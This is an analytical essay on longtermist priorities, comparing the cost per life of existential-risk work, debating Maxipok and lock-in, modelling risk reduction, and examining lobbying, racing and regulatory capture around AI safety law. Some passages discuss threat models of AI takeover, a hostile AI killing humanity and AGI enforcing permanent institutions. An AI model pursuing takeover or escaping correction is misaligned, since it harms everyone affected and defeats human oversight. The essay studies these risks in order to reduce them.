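A programme can pass a government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor, who could save lives more cheaply in another country. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) estimates the cost per life saved of different kinds of work, ignoring future generations.

| Work | Cost per life saved | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
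| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | a proposed fund meets its target |
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 (equivalent) | 10 times as effective as global health |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | about 100 times cheaper than a published estimate |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk |
| Global health | $4,500 | estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator |

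If AI poses a 10 per cent risk to 8 billion people, cutting that risk by a hundredth saves 8 million lives on average, at $375 each. Risk reduction looks cheaper than global health throughout the table, but Lifland calls the result a rough tie because many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. For example, the biological estimate began as about $104,000 per life in a paper that called the figure conservative. Lifland instead used the optimistic end of a much lower range.

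Commenters gave reasons to think the table overstates the cost-effectiveness of risk reduction. One expected later donations to achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion dollars, which would raise the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another pointed out that many people alive today will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, so preventing it would save fewer of them.

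Shulman and Thornley's own figures look worse by this standard. Reducing the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. If the reduction were 0.5 points, each life would still cost $16,000, more than three times GiveWell's figure. On these numbers, a donor who cares equally about everyone alive, and about nobody else, would do better to buy malaria nets.

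Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people don't choose this way. When deciding whether to prevent their own deaths and those of everyone they love or to improve chickens' cages, they won't calculate the cost per life. The US government doesn't use GiveWell's standard either, since it pays millions of dollars to prevent one American death. The objection is therefore stronger against donors than against governments. A donor could still save lives for less than $80,000 each by funding a campaign that moves public money, but only if the campaign has a reasonable chance of success.

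### Self-interest in faster AI

Shulman and Thornley's calculation leaves out the enormous benefits that advanced AI might bring to people alive today. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that people who learn how important AI is but don't care about later generations might want to speed up its development.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows that self-interest can favour accepting a very high risk of death. In its simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, because it would cure ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when the risk is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

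Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay and for progress in safety research, the best wait is often a few years, and longer for people who give less weight to distant years of their own lives. In the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discussion on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse this way of valuing outcomes, all things considered. The model still weakens the claim that selfish and longtermist policies coincide. A selfish person and a longtermist would both support safety research, but the selfish person might oppose a thirty-year halt that the longtermist would welcome.

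### Whether governments follow the analysis

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used cost-benefit analysis to justify limits on air pollution. Under President Biden, the agency estimated that a proposed limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday. In January 2026, under President Trump, the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported.

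The EPA said this was because its earlier figures had implied more certainty than the evidence justified. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency will still estimate the reduction in emissions while it considers other methods. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would keep considering lives saved. But without a dollar value, the health gains no longer count when officials subtract costs from benefits.

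Bracewell (2026), another law firm, notes that business groups had complained for years that the government gave too much weight to the benefits of reducing fine particles. The change suits them, though that doesn't prove their lobbying caused it. The EPA's stated reason would apply even more strongly to global catastrophes. Researchers can study the effects of air pollution because it kills people every year, whereas the 0.1-point reduction in Shulman and Thornley's calculation rests on judgement alone.

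Clean air rules also impose costs on particular companies, which have more reason to lobby than any one member of the public who would benefit. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each taxpayer a little and threaten no industry. A law restricting the most advanced AI models would be much more like a clean air rule. We can't infer from their calculation whether legislators would pass such a law over the objections of AI companies.

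## The reply that far-future work is no harder

Shulman and Thornley's argument from self-interest supports risk reduction, but it doesn't show that people can't improve the far future. MacAskill and Assadi, at Forethought, argue that people can, because governments and companies may soon make decisions with permanent results. The philosopher David Thorstad instead questions the value of risk reduction, arguing that preventing a catastrophe does little for the far future unless humanity then stays safe for a very long time.

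### Futures between the extremes

Maxipok would be a sound rule if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly perfect. The only way to improve humanity's prospects would then be to make the nearly worthless futures less likely, as preventing existential catastrophes does. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and reject it.

Their example, Strong World Government, shows what can go wrong if Dichotomy is false. In it, advanced bioweapons would let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth, and states must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times.

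Suppose the future is worth 100 units without the world government. Its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 if states refuse and 1.00 × 95 = 95 if they agree. Agreeing has an existential impact of +1 and a trajectory impact of −5, but under Maxipok states should still agree. Agreeing would be better only if it removed a risk above 5 per cent, or if the harm faded early enough to affect less than a fifth of the future's value.

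One of the three main arguments for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral causes, but their morals could be mistaken, and they might, for example, build endless temples to a favourite god.

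Another argument is that value has an upper limit, and an ordinary happy civilisation would almost reach it. Few people would give up a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. Futures in which humanity survives could therefore range from excellent to terrible.

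The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than nearly all other uses, so a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may find the best use. If those groups held 30 per cent of the resources, the future would be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better.

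Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the argument on the EA Forum, questioned how much this proves. One suggested that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value, so they would already count as existential catastrophes and Maxipok would cover them. Another noted that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their differences would average out and the total would be hard to influence. A more practical objection was that a rule of thumb can be wrong in some cases and still work better than the alternatives. Strong World Government proves that Maxipok can fail, but not that it often does, and MacAskill and Assadi don't show that people who look for trajectory changes will do more good than people who follow Maxipok.

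### The size of the possible gain

The case for far-future work also depends on how much room there is for improvement. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century above 80 per cent. But he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the two problems would compare as follows:

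- removing all the risk: 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value
- making every surviving future as good as possible: 80% × 90% = 72% of the best feasible value

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the maximum would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

Nobody can eliminate either problem, so the ratio matters only alongside how much of each problem a given effort could solve. If the same effort could solve a 36 times larger share of the survival problem than of the other, the two kinds of work would be equally valuable. MacAskill thinks work on improving surviving futures is more neglected but probably less tractable. He calls its doubtful tractability the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

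The ratio also depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which is a philosophical judgement. If surviving civilisations typically achieved 80 per cent of the best feasible value, each problem would be worth 16 per cent and far-future work would lose its advantage in scale.

### Two routes to lock-in this century

Past institutions and values have changed constantly, which makes permanent influence look unlikely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, replies that technology could remove the causes of much of this change. One such cause is that rulers die and can't choose their successors' values precisely.

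One proposed route to lock-in uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a human can. A government or coalition that dominated the world and wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give the AGI control over military and police machines. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident would destroy them all. When later versions learned new things, it could reload the original to check that their goals hadn't changed. Two rival powers might bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

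The second route is the first division of resources in space. Because stars are so far apart, a group that holds a star system might hold off a much stronger attacker, perhaps with dust clouds or a threat to destroy whatever the attacker wants. The original owners could then keep their shares indefinitely unless they traded or gave them away. Letting settlers keep whatever they reached first would favour the groups that were most powerful at the time, while an auction would favour the richest. Settlement might start soon after AGI. MacAskill suggests that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

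People might influence these events well before the technology exists. A regime that can hold power for 10 years may use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This process would make the survival of democracy in today's most powerful countries important for the far future, even if nobody can yet build a permanent dictatorship.

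MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He isn't confident that the events he describes will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to justify far-future work.

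### Proposed actions

Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals would delay lock-in. These include the temporary ban on acquiring resources in space and the reauthorisation clauses for treaties, as well as international agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power, which could give humanity more time to deliberate before AGI arrives. Their other proposals aim to improve whatever becomes permanent:

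- spreading power among the institutions that will govern AGI, so that no country or company predominates
- encouraging moral reflection and debate before any lock-in, possibly with help from AI
- putting responsible, humble and morally motivated people in charge of designing lasting institutions, instead of ideologues or potential dictators

They suggest that longtermists should work on any event if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. MacAskill would have developers give advanced AI good, reflective values as well as making it accept correction.

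These proposals require different amounts of foresight. A reauthorisation clause can be useful even if its drafters don't know which rules are best, because it lets later governments reconsider. Choosing which values an AGI should enforce requires much more knowledge. A commenter on the forum suspected that the United States, China and Russia would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on permanent values, or even on a permanent way of making decisions.

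### Washing out and AI alignment

MacAskill and Assadi argue that what they call persistence scepticism supports less than its defenders think. This is the view that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, and that the effects of world wars, global dictatorships and changes in morality would all eventually fade. Someone can hold this view and still accept that futures vary widely in value.

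If every effect short of extinction eventually fades, the only long-run aim left is to preserve a civilisation of human origin. An AI that killed all humans would probably build its own civilisation, which would also have originated with us. A strict persistence sceptic therefore has no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, although Ord lists it as the highest priority in *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk.

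Anyone who justifies alignment by its effects on the far future must predict that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one and would stay worse. Forethought sees no strong reason to trust that prediction while refusing to make others about the far future, such as whether American or Chinese domination of the world would turn out better. A sceptic could answer that human-led futures resemble one another much more than they resemble AI-led ones. MacAskill replies that human-led futures probably also differ dramatically in value.

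The same reasoning lowers the estimated long-run value of preventing extinction. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are one half, our region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less to the far future than it would be if nobody replaced us.

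This is a serious problem for anyone who gives AI alignment top priority on long-run grounds while dismissing all other lasting influence. It is less of a problem for a milder view such as Tarsney's, on which the effects of reforms probably fade faster than the effects of survival. It doesn't affect people who want to prevent an AI takeover because it would kill them.

### Forecasts that nobody can test soon

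Sceptics can still object that the route through AGI works only if several forecasts are correct. Developers must build AGI, they must be able to give it stable goals, and powerful people must then use it to make their institutions permanent. If these forecasts were independent and each had an even chance, all three would come true one time in eight. A campaigner would also have to influence the result in the right direction.

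Only the first forecast has a date. MacAskill cites the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100, on one definition of AGI. Researchers could test whether an AI keeps its goals through a year of further training, but they wouldn't learn much about whether it would keep them for a million years. Nobody can test whether a star system can resist invasion until someone has settled one.

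Even a successful AGI-enforced constitution might drift. One forum commenter pointed out that an AGI would have to keep learning about the world, and that new evidence could change how it pursues its goals or even what its concepts mean. For example, an AI whose task is to protect "persons" might extend the word to beings its makers never considered. The commenter also said that rational agents sometimes have reason to act randomly, which over a very long time could break the lock-in by chance. Reloading the original system would guard against some of this drift, but the original might not understand the world it had to govern.

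Advocates of far-future work can reply that near-term efforts also rest on uncertain forecasts. A reader of the newsletter edition of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that nobody knows whether to reduce AI risk by slowing development or by racing to solve alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system. But people deciding now will be able to check near-term forecasts against some evidence within a few decades, which they can't usefully do for a forecast about the next million years.

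### Thorstad's model of risk reduction

Near-term work has its own problem with persistence. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asks how much preventing a catastrophe this century is worth if humanity will face similar dangers in every later century. The basic model comes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

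v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If a century is worth v and the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or 4v. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, raises the future's value to 4.1v if later risks stay the same. The gain is only a tenth of a century's value.

The gain is fv whatever the risk. Surviving this century is worth v plus the value of everything afterwards, for a total of v/r, or 5v in the example. The action raises the chance of surviving by fr, or two percentage points, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Harris explains the result intuitively in *Summary*, an outline of the paper. If risk is high, there isn't much future to save, and if it is low, cutting it by a given fraction lowers it by only a small amount. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would add only v.

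Thorstad tries assumptions that are more favourable to risk reduction. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is worth 0.5v when r is 20 per cent and 50v when r is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of that number, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. If value stays constant but the action cuts risk by 10 per cent in every future century, it is worth five-ninths of v when r starts at 20 per cent. Higher risk therefore tends to lower the long-run value of acting, although longtermists often cite high estimates of risk as a reason to act.

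### The time of perils

The result changes if humanity is living through a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every century afterwards. The later centuries are then worth 0.999v/0.001 = 999v if humanity reaches them, so surviving this century is worth 1,000v in total. Reducing this century's risk by the same two percentage points adds 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, which is 200 times the gain in the basic model.

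Under Thorstad's formula, this advantage shrinks quickly if the dangerous period lasts longer. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

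If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries. If the dangerous period lasts that long, preventing the first catastrophe hardly changes humanity's chance of reaching safety. Reducing near-term risk therefore has an enormous long-run benefit only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a large enough fall in risk and finds none of them convincing. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord expects civilisation to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad says neither explains how these changes would lower risk that much. Even if unity led to a world government, it would protect fewer than seven times as many people as the government of China or India does now, because each country has more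 than 15 per cent of the world's population.

The economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the greatest risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but each country has a reason to spend too little on global safety and let others pay for it.

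Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could reach a colony on Mars. Colonies light years away might have time to prepare, but humanity won't settle any for many millennia.

In a footnote, Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. This scenario resembles MacAskill's first route to lock-in. Anyone who uses the argument to defend the long-run value of preventing extinction must therefore accept a forecast much like the one that far-future work needs. Rejecting such forecasts as untestable weakens that defence as well as the case for far-future work.

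### The present generation

None of this matters to someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe because it would kill people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's package would benefit the people it saved whether humanity lasted another century or another million years. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little against measures that present benefits alone can justify. A tenth of a century's value is also an enormous gain by ordinary standards. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty. An action that lowered this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would gain a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

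### How defenders reply

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell answers that the time of perils needn't be probable. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, quotes his claim that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. In the model, the value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on how far risk might later fall. If a person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that risk will fall to 0.1 per cent per century after this one, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20 per cent for ever, the two-point reduction is worth about 0.3v. If risk might instead fall to one in a million per century, the same 1 per cent chance makes the reduction worth about 200v.

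Thorstad replies that very low later risk is one of several strong claims that must all be true. Risk must be high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then stay low for a million years or more. He doubts that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1 per cent, and says it isn't obvious that it deserves even one in 10¹⁵. People can invent any number of scenarios with enormous stakes, so they need evidence before giving one of them a substantial probability.

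In the comments, Yetter-Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him, because he had used the percentage only to illustrate how expected value works. Thorstad's original paper had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, and Yetter-Chappell is right that a hypothesis with inconclusive support can still be likely enough to dominate the calculation. But the size of the long-run benefit depends on a probability that neither side can measure. If later risk is one in a million, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the hypothesis is true still makes the two-point reduction worth about 2v, whereas a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ adds almost nothing to the original 0.1v.

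The blogger Bentham's Bulldog offers a different reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Even if risk never falls close to zero, advanced technology might let humanity quickly create immense value before it dies out, for instance through huge numbers of happy digital minds. The blogger concedes that this might be a reason to put more weight on developing space sooner, so the reply doesn't clearly favour risk reduction over far-future work.

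Thorstad suggests that his models probably lower the value of other long-run projects too, since an early extinction would cut short any improvement they made. Suppose a reform makes every century 1 per cent better for as long as humanity lasts. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, the reform adds 0.04v and the two-point reduction in risk adds 0.1v. If risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, as in the time of perils, the reform adds 8v and the risk reduction 20v. The ratio is the same because both gains depend on the same later centuries. A reform that lasted only for this century would add 0.008v in either case, so in the time of perils the risk reduction would be worth 2,500 times as much.

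## The objection that powerful interests block near-term measures

Thorstad's formulas begin with a measure that has already lowered the risk. Other critics doubt that governments and companies would adopt such a measure, because the organisations that create the largest dangers profit from them and help write the rules.

### Kemp, Cremer and Crary

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past societies at the University of Cambridge, puts the objection most bluntly. In Mongabay's podcast interview *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he calls weapons manufacturers, fossil fuel companies and big technology companies "agents of doom", his term for large institutions that contribute to catastrophe and profit from it. He thinks very few of them matter. The United States and Russia hold about 85 per cent of nuclear weapons, ten emitters (counting the EU as one)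 produce about 80 per cent of emissions, and he counts three companies at the frontier of AI. In an essay quoted by CSER, the Cambridge centre where he works, he traces all these dangers to "secretive, unchecked, power". Kemp thinks the technical solutions mostly exist. He points to surveys in which majorities in many countries support bans on nuclear and autonomous weapons, but their governments have not delivered them.

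Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* gives the historical argument. A "Goliath" is a society made up of dominance hierarchies, in which some people rank above others and enforce their position by violence. As elites extract more wealth, corruption and infighting increase, until a war, drought or disease brings down a society that might once have survived it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp says rulers often ignore the warning signs because inequality concentrates decisions in the hands of a few people who are partly protected from the danger and would lose by any fundamental change. His modern example is the fossil fuel industry's campaign to make people doubt climate science. Kemp looked broadly at hundreds of states and closely at a few dozen cases, but all of those collapses were local or regional, so applying the pattern to AI or engineered pathogens is an argument by analogy.

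In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend the criticism to existential risk researchers. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining strong longtermism with total utilitarianism (maximising the sum of well-being) and transhumanism (valuing the development of posthuman forms of life). Few people hold all three views, and Cremer and Kemp think the combination suits elites who are adding to the risk. Billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money and often advise its institutions. Ord's *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk, but it recommends research into aligned AGI instead of a moratorium, transparency measures or surveys of citizens.

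In that example, the field's advice coincides with its donors' interests, but the donors may not have caused it. Someone could also recommend research because it is easier to achieve than a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the harm that a remedy can do. Bostrom has argued that humanity might need to monitor everyone to prevent certain catastrophes, and an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

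The philosopher Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, makes the broader charge that longtermism leaves harmful economic and social structures "critically unexamined" and has prospered because it is compatible with the arrangements that produced the danger. She says the climate measures Ord and MacAskill consider, such as clean energy, geoengineering and coordinated emission cuts, all fit within the present economy. She suggests that AI may seem more urgent to them partly because it looks like a problem their usual tools can address. The political theorist Blunt, in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than capitalism. He says effective altruists treat power as a harmless tool and have no theory of how to constrain it, even when its owner means well.

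If Crary is right, an AI safety law treats a symptom. But deeper reforms would threaten powerful people more than such a law does. Kemp proposes capping personal wealth at $10 million and placing juries of randomly chosen citizens alongside company boards. He admits the cap would need a critical mass of countries, probably including a powerful one such as the United States. If AI companies are unlikely to allow a testing requirement, billionaires are even less likely to allow the cap.

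These critics say less about why powerful people would obstruct a measure that also protects them. Economists and political scientists have described several mechanisms that could lead them to do so.

### Companies bear only part of the loss

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to launch a product that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A delay would remove that risk but cost the firm $50 billion.

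- the firm's expected saving: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- expected lives saved: 1% × 8 billion = 80 million

Delaying loses the firm $40 billion on balance, so a board that cares only about the firm's value will launch. For society, leaving out whatever customers lose by waiting, the delay costs $625 per life saved, about a seventh of GiveWell's figure for global health. The firm would delay only if doing so removed at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

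Governments can't handle this problem as they often handle similar ones, by making companies pay for the damage they cause. A firm can't pay out more than it is worth, and after human extinction nobody could sue. The government would have to impose the delay in advance, and the firm would have reason to oppose it because it could lose up to $40 billion.

One reply is that executives and officials would die too. An owner whose 1 per cent of the firm is worth $10 billion would lose $500 million from the delay and save $100 million on average, a net loss of 4 per cent of the holding. But the owner's chance of dying would fall by one percentage point. Many very rich people would accept this, since losing $400 million would hardly change how they live. Self-preservation could therefore persuade an owner to delay even though launching is better for the firm financially.

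An appeal to self-preservation works only on people who believe the risk estimate, and those who stand to make a fortune have a motive to doubt it. Kemp cites the first atomic test in 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including themselves. They thought this extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead. Kemp believes a jury of ordinary citizens would have refused to allow it. An owner may also accept a substantial risk because advanced AI might cure ageing, as in Bostrom's model of life expectancy. Or the owner may expect a competitor to launch the same product next month, in which case delaying would save nobody.

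The reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Kemp's claim that elites are protected is plausible for climate change, since the rich can buy air conditioning and houses on higher ground. It is much less plausible for an AI takeover, because wealth would not obviously help anyone survive one.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost five companies $10 billion each and bring $100 billion of benefits to 330 million Americans. The country would gain $50 billion overall. But each company would have reason to spend heavily on lobbying to avoid losing $10 billion, whereas each citizen would gain about $300 and would get it whether or not they helped to pass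 the law. For most citizens, it wouldn't be worth spending a weekend reading the bill. An existential catastrophe would put each citizen's life at stake instead of $300, but people would still be tempted to leave the campaigning to others.

The known pattern of lobbying fits Olson's argument. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. One expert they interviewed said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year were with industry. These figures show industry's large share of lobbyists and meetings, but not how far the lobbyists changed any law.

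But business interests are often divided, and one well-organised group can then oppose another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established groups that AI threatens, and any of them might try to influence a regulator. The AI industry is also divided. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to move legal duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to those that use them in products, which gives the companies using them a reason to resist.

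Divisions among powerful interests help safety campaigners only if the campaigners' allies have similar aims. Publishers want payment for their work, and professional bodies want to protect their members' jobs. A government could satisfy both without restricting the research most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Racing

A company that wants to be careful may still fear losing to a less careful competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

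The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

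se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team still has a one in five chance of winning, the same as if all had chosen complete safety, so none has gained an advantage by giving up most of its safety.

The result changes when teams learn about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is especially dangerous. These are the chances of disaster from the formulas when μ = 2.

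| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra rivals, greater enmity and more information all tend to raise the risk, but there are exceptions. If skill matters much more (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five. Five teams are safer because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public information can also be safer. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

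Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. In most versions of their model, having fewer developers is safer. This is awkward for Kemp, who regards the concentration of power as the source of the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adds the problem that each company bears only part of the loss. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all three. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on the share of computing power each company spends on making models more capable would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the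 75 per cent from a published scenario, so the results illustrate how the incentives work and aren't forecasts. Competition for the prize explains 65 per cent of the difference in risk, and the companies' failure to count one another's losses explains the rest, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. If the risk at full speed is only 25 per cent, competition explains 44 per cent of the difference.

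In the model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed. Audits might make development safer, but in the model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

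*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of the same pressure. Players in a simplified race responded to their opponent's previous choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in an experiment have far less to lose than the head of an AI company, so this supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

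Fear of death can still stop a race if the danger is large enough. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high. The firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities. This looks like the reverse of what Armstrong and his colleagues found about information. The models probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, whereas firms that advance gradually can watch each other and speed up if a rival cheats.

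Racing also gives companies a reason to want regulation. In the five-team example, each team's expected payoff is 0.2 if all are completely safe and 0.08 if they race, so every team would gain from a law that bound them all. Gan's common limit likewise maximises the three companies' combined payoff. A company may still oppose such a law if it is confident of winning or has foreign rivals that the law doesn't cover.

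### Regulatory capture

Even after a legislature decides to act, the industry may shape the rules to suit itself. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Influence alone doesn't count as capture, because regulators need companies' knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this need makes AI regulation especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and officials who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to businesses with a stake in the answer.

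Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out how this might happen. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

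| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | deciding which problems officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would help China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | paying for research or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | withholding facts about models, such as how a company trained them |
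| Status | 7 | officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | influence over news coverage |

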